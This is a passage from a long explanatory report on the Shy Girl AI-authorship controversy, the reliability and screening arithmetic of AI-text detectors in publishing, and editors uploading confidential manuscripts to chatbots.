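Many accusers were more careful than that. The title of Frankie's video begins "i'm pretty sure", and Roberts and Adams note that its description called it just an opinion. US courts protect opinion and obvious exaggeration. Long Lead's *Journalist Eoin Higgins on the defamation lawsuit that proved his point* reports that a federal judge dismissed a suit by the journalist Matt Taibbi, whom Higgins's book had called "owned" by technology billionaires, because the word was plainly rhetoric. "Slop" is rhetoric too, but whether AI wrote a book is a question of fact, so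 calling the accusation an opinion might not protect everyone who made it.

Tortious interference means wrongfully causing someone to break off a contract or business relationship. Ballard would have to show that an accuser knew about her deal with Hachette, intended to disrupt it or knew the accusation would do so, and caused the cancellation. Spero's post had only 2,125 views, according to thedreydossier, and Hachette cancelled two months later, after questions from the Times. Passing on true information generally doesn't count as interference.

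The copyright claim concerns the pirated file that Pangram tested. Ballard would have to prove that she owned the copyright and that the company copied her work without permission. Pangram could argue that copying the text to analyse it, not to sell it, was fair use. US copyright protects only what a human wrote, so the company could also ask which passages she wrote. To answer, Ballard would probably have to produce the drafts she has so far kept private.

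### What happened to her and her readers

Ballard told the Times that the controversy had changed her life and that her mental health was "at an all time low". She has since taken down her social media accounts, though she spoke several times that spring with thedreydossier's author. It isn't publicly known whether she had to repay any of her advance or has regained the rights to the novel.

Suspicion spread to her other books. acktar points to Reddit threads about AI use in *Sugar* and the novella *We All Rot Eventually*, and The Post reports that Ballard denied those claims too. According to Bini, some readers had doubts about *Sugar* before the scandal, although Ballard has said it drew no AI allegations. Bini finds its voice uneven, with some passages full of grammatical mistakes and others that read as polished and robotic.

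If an LLM was used on *Sugar*, that would hurt her defence, because she says somebody else edited that book, so she would have a second case to explain. But the evidence is weak. Many readers went back to the earlier books after making up their minds about *Shy Girl*, and an uneven voice is common in a first novel.

People who had praised *Shy Girl* also became targets. litlaughluv saw readers call them AI shills, sell-outs and bad readers, and objected that there was nothing shameful about enjoying the book, whoever or whatever wrote it. Ballard received many openly racist and sexist comments, a good number of them unrelated to AI.

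### Whether she had a fair hearing

Audrey Hinson of thedreydossier makes the fullest case for Ballard (The Ankler's *She Quit Hollywood. Now They Subscribe to Her in Secret* spells her surname Henson). Hinson openly sides with Ballard but says that whether Ballard used AI is beside the point. McIlroy had chosen not to approach Ballard, who told Hinson that the Times first contacted her on March 19, the day it published. Hinson contrasts this with the five weeks she says McIlroy had.

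Hinson contrasts this with what happened to McIlroy himself. In July 2024 the distributor Ingram withdrew his book about AI in publishing after an automated filter flagged it as AI-generated. McIlroy, who said AI had touched about one percent of the text, complained on LinkedIn. Within hours an Ingram executive offered to look into it, and the book was back on sale by Monday. Other authors could wait up to 14 business days for an appeal. The cases differ because McIlroy had used AI openly to demonstrate the tools, but he could get the decision reviewed quickly and Ballard apparently could not.

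Foster also declines to argue that Ballard is innocent, but objects that the public reached a verdict before any institution had investigated. Foster weakens this argument slightly by stating that Hachette ran three detectors on the book. Hachette hasn't said this, and Foster may have confused its review with McIlroy's tests, which used a similar set of tools. Westenberg, in *The AI writing witchhunt is idiotic*, thinks a reader's gut feeling is far too unreliable a reason to end a career.

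Some of Ballard's defenders think race affected how people treated her. Ballard is Black, and Bini and The Post compare her with James Frey, a white author best known for a memoir he partly invented. Frey has talked openly about using AI in his fiction, and told the Centre Pompidou that he wanted "to write the best book possible" with every tool available. Bini and The Post say he faced little or no comparable backlash.

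The comparison is weakened by the fact that Frey disclosed his use of AI, while Ballard denies any. Readers may feel deceived by an author who hides AI use, a complaint they don't have against Frey. A closer comparison would be with a white novelist accused of hidden AI use after a similar success. The Post also cites a figure that white authors wrote 95 percent of about 8,000 works of fiction published between 1950 and 2018. That is strong evidence about who gets published, but it doesn't show much about how readers treat someone they suspect of using AI.

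The racist abuse is good evidence that race made the experience worse for Ballard, but there is no comparable evidence that race influenced Hachette's decision. Roberts and Adams suggest that detectors' bias against African American English may have counted against her, but they cite nothing from the novel to support this.

Others thought Hachette owed its readers a firm response. The A.V. Club called the cancellation encouraging, and Cavender writes that many readers trust the Big Five to publish novels by humans. A publisher doesn't need proof beyond reasonable doubt to stop selling a book. If it no longer believes the author wrote the text, it can't honestly keep selling the book as that author's work.

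This is a strong argument for suspending sales quickly, but a weaker one for cancelling the book before hearing from its author. But Hachette kept the UK edition in shops for seven weeks after the video came out. Even acktar, who dislikes the novel and doubts the story about the editor, thinks Hachette deserves more of the anger than Ballard does.

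## How well publishers can detect AI-written manuscripts

Ten days after Hachette cancelled *Shy Girl*, the Guardian reported on how others in publishing were trying to recognise AI-written manuscripts. One editor at a Big Five publisher used several AI detectors but didn't trust them. Kate Nash, a literary agent, talked about formulaic submission letters. A formulaic letter is weak evidence that the novel was AI-written, because writers copied query letters from templates long before chatbots existed, and a writer might use a chatbot only for the letter.

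Dorn contacted more than 30 editors for the New Statesman in April, and none would say how they dealt with AI-generated submissions. Any admission would have added to the blame they were already getting on social media. The one person in corporate publishing who did talk, anonymously, feared a "slow bleed" of AI-generated writing into traditional publishing. "After Shy Girl, every editor is nervous," a publishing executive told the Financial Times, as quoted by The Week.

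### Who uses detectors

In July 2025 Jennifer Herrera, an agent at the David Black Literary Agency, told Jane Friedman that the agency had discussed buying software to score manuscripts for AI. Herrera believed publishers were already using such tools or soon would be, because they needed to know they could copyright what they bought.

In the spring of 2026, Friedman did not believe that any of the Big Five publishers widely used detection software at any stage. Some publishers tested manuscripts from authors under contract and used the score to start a conversation with them. An agent quoted by Friedman said that academic publishers had kept up with AI from the start, while trade publishing had been "rather laissez-faire". According to The Irish Times, most big publishers relied on authors to be open about using AI.

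Friedman (2026) reports in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* that by November Penguin Random House had said openly that it used AI detection. Cornerstone, part of its UK arm, had reportedly run a debut novel through Pangram that month or shortly before, and the result led the author's agent, Sara O'Keefe, to drop her. O'Keefe had asked the author on their first call whether she used AI, and the author had said no. In a letter to colleagues, reprinted in a Substack note by Kathleen Schmidt, O'Keefe wrote that she had learned of the concerns at nine that morning.

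Friedman says agents and publishers who use a detector mostly use Pangram. It isn't clear whether Penguin Random House scans everything it receives, only the books it is about to buy, or only those that already worry an editor. The answer affects how much anyone should trust a flag.

### Why screening differs from testing one book

Pangram tested *Shy Girl* because readers had already accused it of being AI-written. A publisher that scans every submission has no reason to suspect any particular author, and most of the authors it tests will be innocent.

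Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 manuscripts, of which LLMs wrote 500 and people wrote 9,500. Its detector catches 475 of the 500. How many innocent authors it flags along with them depends on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Innocent authors flagged | All manuscripts flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 | 476 | 0.2 percent |
| 1 in 200 | about 48 | 523 | 9 percent |
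| 1 in 100 | 95 | 570 | 17 percent |
| 1 in 50 | 190 | 665 | 29 percent |

A detector that wrongly flags only 1 in 100 human-written manuscripts can still be wrong about one in six of the manuscripts it flags, or 95 out of 570.

The share of flagged manuscripts that people wrote is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*], where *p* is the proportion of all manuscripts that LLMs wrote, *f* is the false-positive rate and *c* is the proportion of AI manuscripts the detector catches. The result depends heavily on *p*, which no publisher knows. If the false-positive rate stays at 1 in 100 and LLMs wrote only 50 of the 10,000 manuscripts, the detector flags about 48 of those and 100 that people wrote, so two flags in three are wrong. If LLMs wrote 2,000, only one flag in 25 is wrong.

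A detector's flag therefore deserves more trust when the manuscript comes from a source where AI text is common, such as Kindle Unlimited. An editor looking for popular books there can take a flag more seriously than an agent who rarely receives AI-written novels and so should be the most cautious.

A publisher also has to decide how much marked text is enough to flag a novel, because the detector judges hundreds of segments separately. Even if it wrongly marks only one segment in 1,000, at random, about 18 percent of human-written novels with 200 segments will contain at least one marked segment. If a publisher questioned every author whose novel had a marked segment, it would question about 1,700 innocent people out of 9,500. Acting only when at least a quarter of the text is marked would spare nearly all of them, but a novel with two AI-generated chapters would get through. A high cutoff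 also wouldn't help an author whose style resembles an LLM's on every page.

Agents usually offer a novel to several publishers at once, which makes false positives harder to avoid. If all the publishers use Pangram, one false positive could lead every one of them to reject the book. If each uses a different detector, the author has to pass all of them to avoid being flagged. Three detectors that each wrongly flag 1 percent of human-written books, independently of one another, would together flag about 3 percent.

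The Big Five editor with several detectors could instead act only when all of them flag a manuscript. That would nearly eliminate false positives if the detectors' errors were unrelated, but the errors probably overlap because companies train detectors on similar material. It would also let more AI text through, because three independent detectors that each catch 95 percent of AI manuscripts would all flag only 86 percent of them.

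### Which error rates the evidence supports

Pangram claims a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the lowest in the table. GPTZero claims 99 percent accuracy, which is harder to compare because accuracy combines false positives and false negatives. On a test set that is half human-written and half AI-written, a detector with 99 percent accuracy could have a false-positive rate anywhere from zero to 1 in 50.

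Someone who screens text at scale can also start by deciding how many false accusations to tolerate. Jabarian and Imas (2025) set a strict limit of 0.5 percent, or 1 in 200. Of the four detectors they tested, only Pangram could stay within that limit and still catch AI text well. The limit would still allow 48 authors in the example to be wrongly flagged.

Independent evidence for Pangram's much lower figure comes mainly from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, which reports two flags in 20,100 pages, almost exactly the rate the company claims. For books, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, ran Pangram on previews of 9,923 e-books released in 2020–22, nearly all of them before ChatGPT, and it marked almost none of them as AI. If Pangram routinely mistook human writing for AI, it should have flagged many more of these books.

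The 0.04 percent rate that Chakrabarty and colleagues give for Pangram 3.3 may not hold for novels, because it comes from an evaluation, probably the company's own, on texts from 15 domains. They also note that this version had fewer false positives on non-native English writing than earlier versions.

Small tests can expose a bad detector but can't show that any detector is accurate enough for screening. The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* tested five detectors on ten of the writers' organisation's own articles from 2022 or earlier. Pangram scored all ten at zero, and Originality.ai scored none above 1 percent. Grammarly scored two articles at 7 and 9 percent and the rest at zero. ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5 to 76 percent, including 66 percent for an obituary of Joan Didion, and Sidekicker.ai scored every article at 71 percent or more.

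Nobody should use those last two to judge an author. But even a detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of all human texts would have about a 1 in 20 chance of correctly passing ten in a row. To show with similar confidence that a detector wrongly flags no more than 1 in 10,000 human texts, the Guild would have needed about 30,000 articles without an error. Its articles are also short non-fiction, and a detection company could have trained on them.

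Requarth, who had attacked detection companies after the *Shy Girl* news, corrected himself on April 17. After going back to the technical literature and speaking to independent computer scientists, he concluded that Pangram was quite accurate on fully AI-generated text from the major models, even in short pieces.

The evidence therefore supports a false-positive rate well below 1 in 200 for Pangram on ordinary prose, and perhaps as low as the company claims. It doesn't establish that rate for literary novels, and Pangram's own rate for poems, 3.5 percent, suggests that writing in unusual styles may be wrongly flagged more often. Other detectors need to be tested separately. An editor who reads that "AI detectors" are accurate and then uses a free one from a web search could do serious harm by wrongly accusing an author.

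### What detectors miss and where they disagree

Publishers will mostly receive manuscripts that people and LLMs produced together, which are harder to classify than the fully AI-generated text used in most tests. Detectors classify most text lightly polished by AI as human, as *SnapJudge* found with an open version of Pangram's method. This may not matter to a publisher that only wants to exclude AI-generated novels, but a publisher that forbids all AI editing can't enforce that rule with a detector.

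Friedman says a Pangram report on a mixed manuscript may mark the first seven paragraphs of a chapter as human, the next 18 as AI and the last one as human, and a later chapter as entirely AI. An editor who received such a report might wonder whether the book is worth the risk and how the author would work in future, but would at least have specific pages to ask about.

AI text that imitates a particular author is also more likely to go undetected. The research group Epoch AI tested imitations of 99 authors on the detector versions available in June 2026. Pangram missed 10.1 percent of them and GPTZero missed 10.8 percent. When a verdict of "mixed" also counted as a detection, the miss rates fell to 6.1 and 8.8 percent.

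At the miss rate Epoch AI found, a detector would still catch about 450 of the 500 AI manuscripts in the example, which is better than some forecasts implied. The ghostwriter Josh Bernoff told Friedman in 2025 that detection would probably become meaningless as AI improved and people customised it, for example by building a chatbot on the four million words of his blog. Epoch AI tested only one kind of imitation, on passages rather than books, so a model trained on one writer's work could evade detection more often.

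A manuscript's narrative choices may also be evidence of AI authorship. *StoryScope* (2026) found that a program could use these choices to distinguish AI fiction from human fiction, and that it kept more than 97 percent of its performance when the surface style was removed. That might help with text whose sentences someone has reworked. It would help less if a person invented the plot and an LLM wrote the prose, as the reader chandlerks suspects happened with *Shy Girl*.

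Detectors often disagree about the same book. Pangram flagged the novel that Cornerstone ran through it, but two other detectors reportedly didn't, and Schmidt wondered why Pangram had. Pangram may have caught something that weaker products missed, or it may have been wrong, and an editor can't tell which by counting how many detectors agree.

A single detector can also give opposite results for nearly identical text. Antonio Bricio, the engineering consultant whose chapter went from certainly AI to certainly human after a few deletions, had already been rejected by 20 agents and spent months revising his novel. When he asked Originality.ai about the conflicting results, a customer-service representative told him he might need a different model of the program if it had wrongly flagged his work, The Irish Times reports. An author can't learn from that advice which result an agent would have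 seen. If an agency had scanned the earlier draft, Bricio might never have known why it rejected him.

Some writers think a detector will flag them because AI companies trained their models on pirated copies of their books. The novelist Rene Denfeld suggested this after a program marked some of her work as AI. Friedman calls this a misunderstanding. An LLM learns from so much text that few living authors could noticeably influence its ordinary style. But a poor detector may mark very famous old texts, such as *Frankenstein* or the US Constitution, as AI because the training data contains so many copies of them.

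The Authors Guild makes a more plausible version of the argument, that polished human prose resembles LLM output because LLMs learned from polished prose. But its own test suggests that this isn't a problem for every detector, since Pangram correctly classified the polished articles that ZeroGPT classified less reliably.

### How much AI text is in new books

Two large studies have used Pangram to measure AI text in new e-books. Reimers and Waldfogel randomly sampled 48,193 English-language e-books released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025, across all 30 of its categories. They ran 1,000 words of each book's preview through Pangram and counted the book as containing AI text unless the detector rated the excerpt fully human. They weighted the results to match the number of books released in each category and month. The share containing AI text was close to zero through 2022, rose to 30 percent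 during 2023 and 45 percent during 2024, and passed 60 percent during 2025.

They also estimated the AI share without a detector. Monthly releases roughly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, so if AI accounts for all the growth, it accounts for about two thirds of releases in the peak month. The two methods gave similar estimates throughout the period. They assumed that nothing else caused the growth, and the second method misses established authors who started using AI without publishing more, but the agreement makes a large detector error unlikely.

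Chakrabarty and colleagues scanned whole books chapter by chapter, after removing material such as front matter and author biographies. None of the books disclosed any AI text, but 37 percent contained some. That figure is lower than Reimers and Waldfogel's, partly because the sample leaves out books that sold almost nothing and covers only fiction, while Reimers and Waldfogel found especially high shares in travel and computer books.

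Wrongly flagged books make little difference to the totals in a market survey. If 40 percent of new books are written by humans and a detector wrongly flags 1 in 100 of them, the estimated AI share rises from 60 percent to 60.4. In the screening example, the same error rate would put 95 innocent authors under suspicion.

Missed AI text is a bigger problem for the estimates. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that mention suspected AI, warns that prevalence is hard to establish because detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how someone produced the text. If many authors use AI only to polish their sentences, both studies may have missed them. A preview also can't reveal AI text that appears only later in the book.

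Both samples consist mainly of books that no publisher selected, so they don't show how much AI text the Big Five publish. However, Chakrabarty and colleagues mention that traditional publishers picked up a few of the titles in their sample during the study, without saying whether those contained AI text. An editor looking for proof of demand would have noticed the most successful book with substantial AI text, which sold 80,431 copies in a year.

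### Whether publishers should use them at all

Friedman argues that detectors give editors a reason to ask authors about AI use. An editor may find it easier to cite a third party's measurement than to tell an author that the prose feels artificial, and when a report marks particular passages, the two can discuss them. Friedman adds that people who call detection inaccurate usually haven't used Pangram, or haven't tried the paid version on more than a couple of thousand words. Pangram says it would rather miss AI text than accuse a human author.

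Editors who refuse to use detection software will still suspect some manuscripts, and they will make mistakes too. In a study by Russell and colleagues, practised readers judging individually caught 93 percent of AI articles and wrongly accused about 4 percent of human ones. The articles were short non-fiction, but an editor who did as well on the 10,000 manuscripts would suspect 465 AI-written books and 380 human ones. Almost half of those suspicions would be wrong, a far higher share than with a good detector.

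Some publishers prefer to rely on trust. Alana Wilcox, editorial director of the Canadian publisher Coach House Books, says in *Publishers rely on trust, not tech, to ensure books aren't AI-generated* (McGrath, 2026) that existing tools aren't reliable and that the company asks writers to be upfront about AI-generated material. This approach avoids false accusations based on software errors, but authors can still hide their use of AI.

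An older objection to AI detectors concerns fairness and values more than accuracy. The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI was most definitely used in writing this article* (2023) noted that early detectors were biased against non-native writers of English, and warned academic publishers that routine checks would signal disapproval of all AI-assisted writing. Better detectors have weakened the first point, but a publisher still has to decide which uses of AI it objects to before a detector's score is useful.

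The Authors Guild doesn't ask publishers to give up detectors, but it says they should disclose their methods, track their tools' accuracy, give authors a full opportunity to respond, and never cancel a book on a detector's result alone. In its later guidance, *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026), the Guild notes that publishers had already cancelled several books for supposedly containing AI text. In *Literary agents need a united approach on AI detection*, Kelly Farber argues that agents should respond collectively to what she calls witch hunts. Without a collective response, an author's chances may depend on which detector an agency buys and where it sets the cutoff.

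In *The endgame of publishing's AI-generated book problem*, Bernoff expects publishers to combine detector results, authors' assurances and instinct, and thinks detection software will improve but never catch up with AI models. Combining the three is sensible if each can outweigh the others, but much less so if the detector score always decides the outcome.

How editors raise the subject will matter a good deal. Friedman suggests that an editor might begin, "I can tell AI has been involved in some way", and ask the author to explain how. An innocent author would take this to mean that the editor had already decided. An editor who shows the author the marked passages and asks how they came about would learn as much without presuming guilt. The author would also need time to answer, and O'Keefe wrote to colleagues about her client on the day she heard of the concerns.

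## Agents' complaint that editors put manuscripts into ChatGPT

In early April 2026, when editors were already nervous about authors using chatbots, the literary agent Gordon Wise of Curtis Brown complained to The Bookseller that some editors were uploading confidential manuscripts to ChatGPT to "read" them quickly. Wise called this "not responsible behaviour" because it handed an author's property to a third party. He had come to believe the practice was widespread after conversations at the London Book Fair in March. The journalist Bruce Barcott, who quotes Wise at length in the newsletter AI Humanist, found the news alarming.

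In Zona Motel's *On Hachette's Internal Use of AI*, the novelist Mesha Maren adds that, according to Wise, editors were allegedly using ChatGPT's summaries and comparisons instead of considering submissions personally.

All of this is an agent's account of what other people said. Wise named no editor or publisher, and no editor seems to have publicly admitted doing it. The Bookseller attributed the claim to an agent in its headline and limited it to "some" editors, but Barcott wrote that editors were doing it "routinely". But Wise sells books to these editors and had little to gain by accusing them. Wise is also not against AI, and told the magazine that it could be useful if people used it responsibly.

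Clare Alexander of the agency Aitken Alexander said that agencies' rights teams were struggling to find out which publishers used AI tools and to agree on contract wording. *Author Editor Relationships in the Age of AI* (Rae, 2026) also quotes a guess by one reader of The Bookseller, who thought it "inconceivable" that anyone in publishing would not upload manuscripts to save work.

### What the surveys measured

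Rae reports that 22 percent of respondents to The Bookseller's 2025 survey of the trade about AI said they were "very much encouraged" to use generative AI, and 68 percent said their company had a policy on it. A policy might forbid or allow uploading manuscripts, so the 68 percent figure doesn't show how well authors were protected.

Two North American surveys also found that AI use was common. The Book Industry Study Group, a US trade body, reports that 46 percent of individuals and 48 percent of organisations said they used AI in its 2025 survey, which had 559 responses. Publishers Weekly's *The Publishing Workshops Taking a Red Pen to AI* (2025) reports that 63 percent of respondents to a salary and jobs survey that year said their companies used AI in some way. None of these figures measures how many editors put manuscripts into a chatbot, because they also count people who use AI for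 other tasks, such as tidying a spreadsheet.

Some publishers are open about using software to sort submissions. Watkins Media, a British company, uses Storywise to keep good queries from getting lost in crowded inboxes. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Publishing in 2025* (2025) describes how the program can summarise manuscripts, suggest comparable titles and offer critiques, while people decide what to publish. Authors may dislike this, but they know about it before submitting. Wise objected to editors doing something similar without permission, on a service their employer might not control.

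### What happens to an uploaded manuscript

When an editor attaches a novel to a chat, the service copies the file to its own or a contractor's servers and passes the text to the LLM with the editor's request. Using that text to write a summary doesn't change the model. The manuscript can affect a model only if the company later uses the conversation for training.

Whether the company may do so depends mainly on the type of account. The terms below applied to personal accounts in the second half of 2026. They come from the help pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, except for Gemini's default and its 72-hour and three-year periods, which come from a summary by Terms.Law.

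| Personal account | Use of chats for training | How long the company keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (Free, Plus, Pro) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Claude (Free, Pro, Max) | The user has to choose | Up to 30 days after deletion, or up to five years in de-identified form if the user allows training |
| Gemini | Yes, unless the user turns the setting off | 18 months by default, 72 hours with the setting off, up to three years if a person has reviewed the chat |

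An editor could easily misunderstand these settings. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, opting out of training covers only new conversations, so an editor who opts out after uploading a novel may be too late to keep it out of training. Even after opting out, an editor who clicks thumbs-up on a summary may allow OpenAI to train on the whole conversation, including the manuscript.

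Deleting the chat may not remove the manuscript either, because ChatGPT can save an uploaded file separately in the user's library. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* warns that the user must delete that copy as well. The company can also keep deleted material longer for security or legal reasons. The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, led to a court order to keep user data.

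A limited number of OpenAI's staff and contractors may read users' content, for example to investigate abuse. They may also read it to improve the models, unless the user has opted out. OpenAI tells users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used", and this seems to include another person's unpublished novel.

A publisher's business account has stricter data terms than an editor's personal one. OpenAI doesn't train on material from ChatGPT Business or Enterprise unless the customer agrees, and Enterprise customers can set their own retention policy. Anthropic doesn't train on commercial customers' data either, unless they send feedback or otherwise permit it, according to the privacy company DeleteMe. Wise's phrase "open AI platforms" suggests that editors used personal accounts, but a business licence wouldn't address the complaint that they weren't reading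 the books.

### Whether uploading a manuscript publishes it

Barcott goes much further than Wise and argues that anyone who feeds an unpublished novel into a chatbot has "effectively published that novel", because the model stores whatever users give it and other people can get it out again. Barcott cites researchers at Stony Brook, Carnegie Mellon and Columbia who got ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek to reproduce 85 to 90 percent of copyrighted books, including verbatim passages of 450 words. Barcott doesn't trust the opt-out settings, because technology companies have broken promises about privacy before.

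The research is a good reason to doubt companies that deny their models contain copies of books. But it concerns well-known published novels such as *Gilead* and *Life of Pi*, which were in the models' training data, probably many times over in copies, extracts and quotations. Models memorise repeated text much more readily than text that appears once. For a stranger to get an unpublished novel out of ChatGPT, the editor's settings would have to allow training, OpenAI would have to include that conversation, the model would have to memorise the text after very little exposure to it, and the stranger would have to find a prompt that retrieved it. This could happen, but it is unlikely for any one manuscript.

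Uploading a manuscript to ChatGPT isn't publication in the legal sense either, because it only sends the file to one company for processing. US copyright law defines publication as distributing copies to the public, or offering them to a group of people for further distribution. Barcott also says that these editors are breaking copyright law, which is plausible but not certain. The upload makes a copy that the author didn't approve, but a publisher might reply that anyone who submits a novel expects the staff to copy it while they consider it, or that the copying is fair use.

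An editor who puts a manuscript into ChatGPT is more like one who emails it to an outside reader without asking the author. The public can't read it, but the author has lost control of a copy, which a data breach or lawsuit could expose. That is reason enough for concern if the plot is secret or a memoir names people, and it is close to what Wise actually said.

### The Authors Guild's statement and clause

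The Authors Guild responded on April 16 that editors, agents and anyone else with access to authors' work should not put a manuscript into a consumer chatbot without the author's written permission, because doing so "may constitute a violation" of copyright or privacy. It also said that publishers using such chatbots should opt out of training and make sure their internal systems don't use manuscripts for training either.

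The statement came with a model clause for publishing contracts, which the Guild revised on April 22. The revised clause bars publishers from uploading the work or the author's personal information to "consumer-facing AI systems" to generate things like summaries, assessments or marketing copy, unless the author agrees in writing or the contract provides otherwise. If the author agrees, the publisher must make sure that outside AI companies don't train on the manuscript.

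The revision weakened the clause. Under the Authors Guild's first version, publishers needed the author's written permission, and no other part of the contract could override that requirement. That version also barred publishers from editing with AI beyond basic spelling and grammar checks, and required them to promise that AI had not created any changes they proposed to text or art. The revised clause forbids only *substantial* editing with AI and drops the promise about proposed changes. The statement above it still opposes all AI editing beyond basic checks because it could put AI-generated text into an author's book, which matters to an author who has promised a publisher original work.

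The exception for what the contract provides matters because some publishers' contracts already allow some uses of AI. According to Jane Friedman's *Authors Guild Adds a New AI Clause to Their Model Contract*, Penguin Random House introduced a clause in 2024 that lets it use an author's work with AI tools "in the normal course of Publisher's operations", though not to generate new books in the same style. Maren quotes newer wording from Knopf, a Penguin Random House imprint, which covers only AI tools that the publisher controls and gives indexing and book club questions as examples. That wording presumably wouldn't cover an editor's personal ChatGPT account. It is less clear whether a summary for an acquisitions meeting counts as normal operations.

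The Guild's clause has a larger gap, because it binds a publisher only after the author has signed a contract, and Wise was complaining about submissions, which editors read before then. To protect submissions, an agent would have to set conditions when sending out the manuscript. Academic publishers have dealt with the problem by instructing their own editors. Elsevier's policy, *The use of generative AI and AI-assisted technologies in the editing process*, tells book editors not to upload any part of an author's manuscript to a generative AI tool, and UCL Press tells editors and peer reviewers not to upload proposals or manuscripts.

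Friedman had not heard of any agent or author getting the Guild's clause into a contract. She doubts it would restrain staff anyway, since a publisher can hardly know what each employee does with a chatbot. She thinks publishers that want to stop unauthorised use would do better to give staff a closed system designed for the work. This seems right, because overworked editors will keep looking for help with their reading even if a contract forbids it.

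Some agents have gone further than the Guild. One told Wired that the agency's contracts now say a manuscript "can't be run through an LLM". Read literally, this wording would also stop a publisher from checking the book with Pangram, because Pangram's detector is a language model.

### What publishing staff told Wired

In October 2026 Wired published much broader evidence of AI use inside publishers, from interviews with more than two dozen workers who stayed anonymous for fear of losing their jobs. They described AI use at HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster and Hachette that the companies had not disclosed to the public or cleared with authors. According to Bot Mutiny's *HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster and Hachette Staff Say Publishers Quietly Use AI* (2026), which summarises the report, the workers said publishers used tools such as Claude and ChatGPT for emails to agents, publicity, back-cover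 copy and cover art, often because executives wanted it.

One employee said HarperCollins had bought Claude licences and then "realized they didn't know how to implement them". Managers picked dozens of staff as "AI Champions" to meet monthly and find uses for the tools. When some raised legal, ethical and environmental objections that spring, the person leading the meeting called such problems the cost of doing business. HarperCollins did not respond to Wired.

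Simon & Schuster staff recalled a workshop where OpenAI's representatives suggested using ChatGPT to write to literary agents, and a 2024 contest with a $10,000 prize for the best use of AI. The company had since promoted AI less because employees kept complaining. Then word spread that it was testing Skan AI, software that watches how people work and looks for tasks to automate, supposedly at the urging of its owner, the investment firm KKR. Employees feared that the software would spy on them and then replace them, and began collecting signatures on a letter to the chief executive, Greg Greeley, expressing "strong opposition".

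Greeley replied on October 6 that the company had been exploring a Skan AI product but had not decided to use it. He said he had not seen the materials until staff raised concerns the day before. A spokeswoman told Wired that employees could use a limited number of approved AI tools but didn't have to.

A second Wired report on October 28 covered all of the Big Five and added complaints from bestselling authors. One found invented quotations from their own novel in the publisher's marketing copy and said the publisher "gaslit" them when they objected, according to The A.V. Club's *Read This*. Macmillan staff remembered a 2024 party welcoming an office chatbot called NOA, which was later phased out. Some said the company was now trying to bring in Google's Gemini. A Macmillan spokeswoman replied that its leadership had not directed anyone to use Gemini in publishing books, including to evaluate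 agents' submission letters, though employees could have done so on their own initiative.

Most of this is anonymous testimony, but it comes from many people inside the companies, and Simon & Schuster confirmed parts of it. It is good evidence that large publishers use AI in marketing and office work, but much weaker evidence for Wise's claim about manuscripts. The most specific detail is that several HarperCollins editors asked whether they could paste a full manuscript into an outside AI tool, and the legal team said no. That shows that editors wanted to do it and that at least one publisher forbade it, but not how many did so without asking.

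The evidence about rejection letters is weaker still. Agents had begun to suspect that certain editors were writing them with AI, and workers at all three companies told Wired they believed the agents were right. *AI: Publishing's 'Voluntold' AI Revolt* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the agents had compared letters from the same editors and recognised signs of AI writing. But formulaic wording in a rejection is little proof that an editor used AI, just as it would be little proof against an author in a query letter.

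Workload probably explains much of the reluctant use. One employee described teams cut to five or six people who were "doing double or triple the number of books".

### Hachette's "operational" and "creative" uses

International Business Times UK's *Publishers Accused of Using AI Behind the Scenes as Authors Face Scrutiny* (2026) put the charge of a double standard in its headline. Maren had accused Hachette of this in April because it had cancelled Ballard's book but had also been in talks with Alighieria, a Spanish firm that sells AI editing software. The evidence was thin. Alighieria's co-founder confirmed the contact but later said Hachette had never been a customer, and Maren's essay, which first said the two companies "negotiated", now says they "talked".

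Hachette told Wired in October that it supports AI for "operational purposes" when this helps its authors' books reach more readers. It does not support AI for creative uses, which it said include communicating with authors and partners.

A publisher can reasonably use a chatbot for a sales report and still refuse a novel written by one. People buy a novel for the author's writing, and an author who sells one to a publisher vouches for that writing. Press releases aren't sold, and few readers care who wrote them. Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* (2026) notes that Hachette has filed or joined cases against Google and Meta. A publisher can object to companies taking books without payment and still use AI without hypocrisy, but its position is more awkward if the tool it pays for comes from a company that trained on those books. One author told Wired that publishers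 were taking settlements from AI companies and then using AI themselves, "feeding at both sides of the trough".

The distinction is harder to apply to work that falls between the two categories. Back-cover copy might count as operational because it helps a book reach readers, but it is also writing that they read. A cover illustration would ordinarily count as creative work, though the accounts of Wired's report don't specify which of the three publishers used AI for covers. Copy editing is also unclear. An employee of Little, Brown, a Hachette imprint, told Maren that they were happy to learn about AI tools that help production editors with repetitive tasks. Few authors would mind a tool that only fixes commas, but one that rewrites sentences produces AI-edited text, which is what Ballard says happened to *Shy Girl*.

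Hachette clearly forbids using AI for letters to agents. If staff are right that its editors used AI for rejections, those editors broke the company's rule, and Hachette failed to enforce it rather than holding itself to a lower standard. The manuscript summaries that Wise complained about are neither clearly allowed nor clearly forbidden. A summary of a submission doesn't help one of Hachette's authors reach readers, because Hachette hasn't bought the book yet, and the summary may never be sent outside the company. Hachette didn't say in its reply, as reported, whether its editors may use AI to make these summaries.

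The complaint is most convincing about disclosure. Hachette asks authors to disclose whether they used AI in writing a book, but its staff told Wired that the company used AI on those books without telling the authors. Emma Dries, an agent who used to work in editorial at HarperCollins and Penguin Random House, said publishers need to be clear about "what is being used and when".

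## Contracts and disclosure rules for authors who use AI

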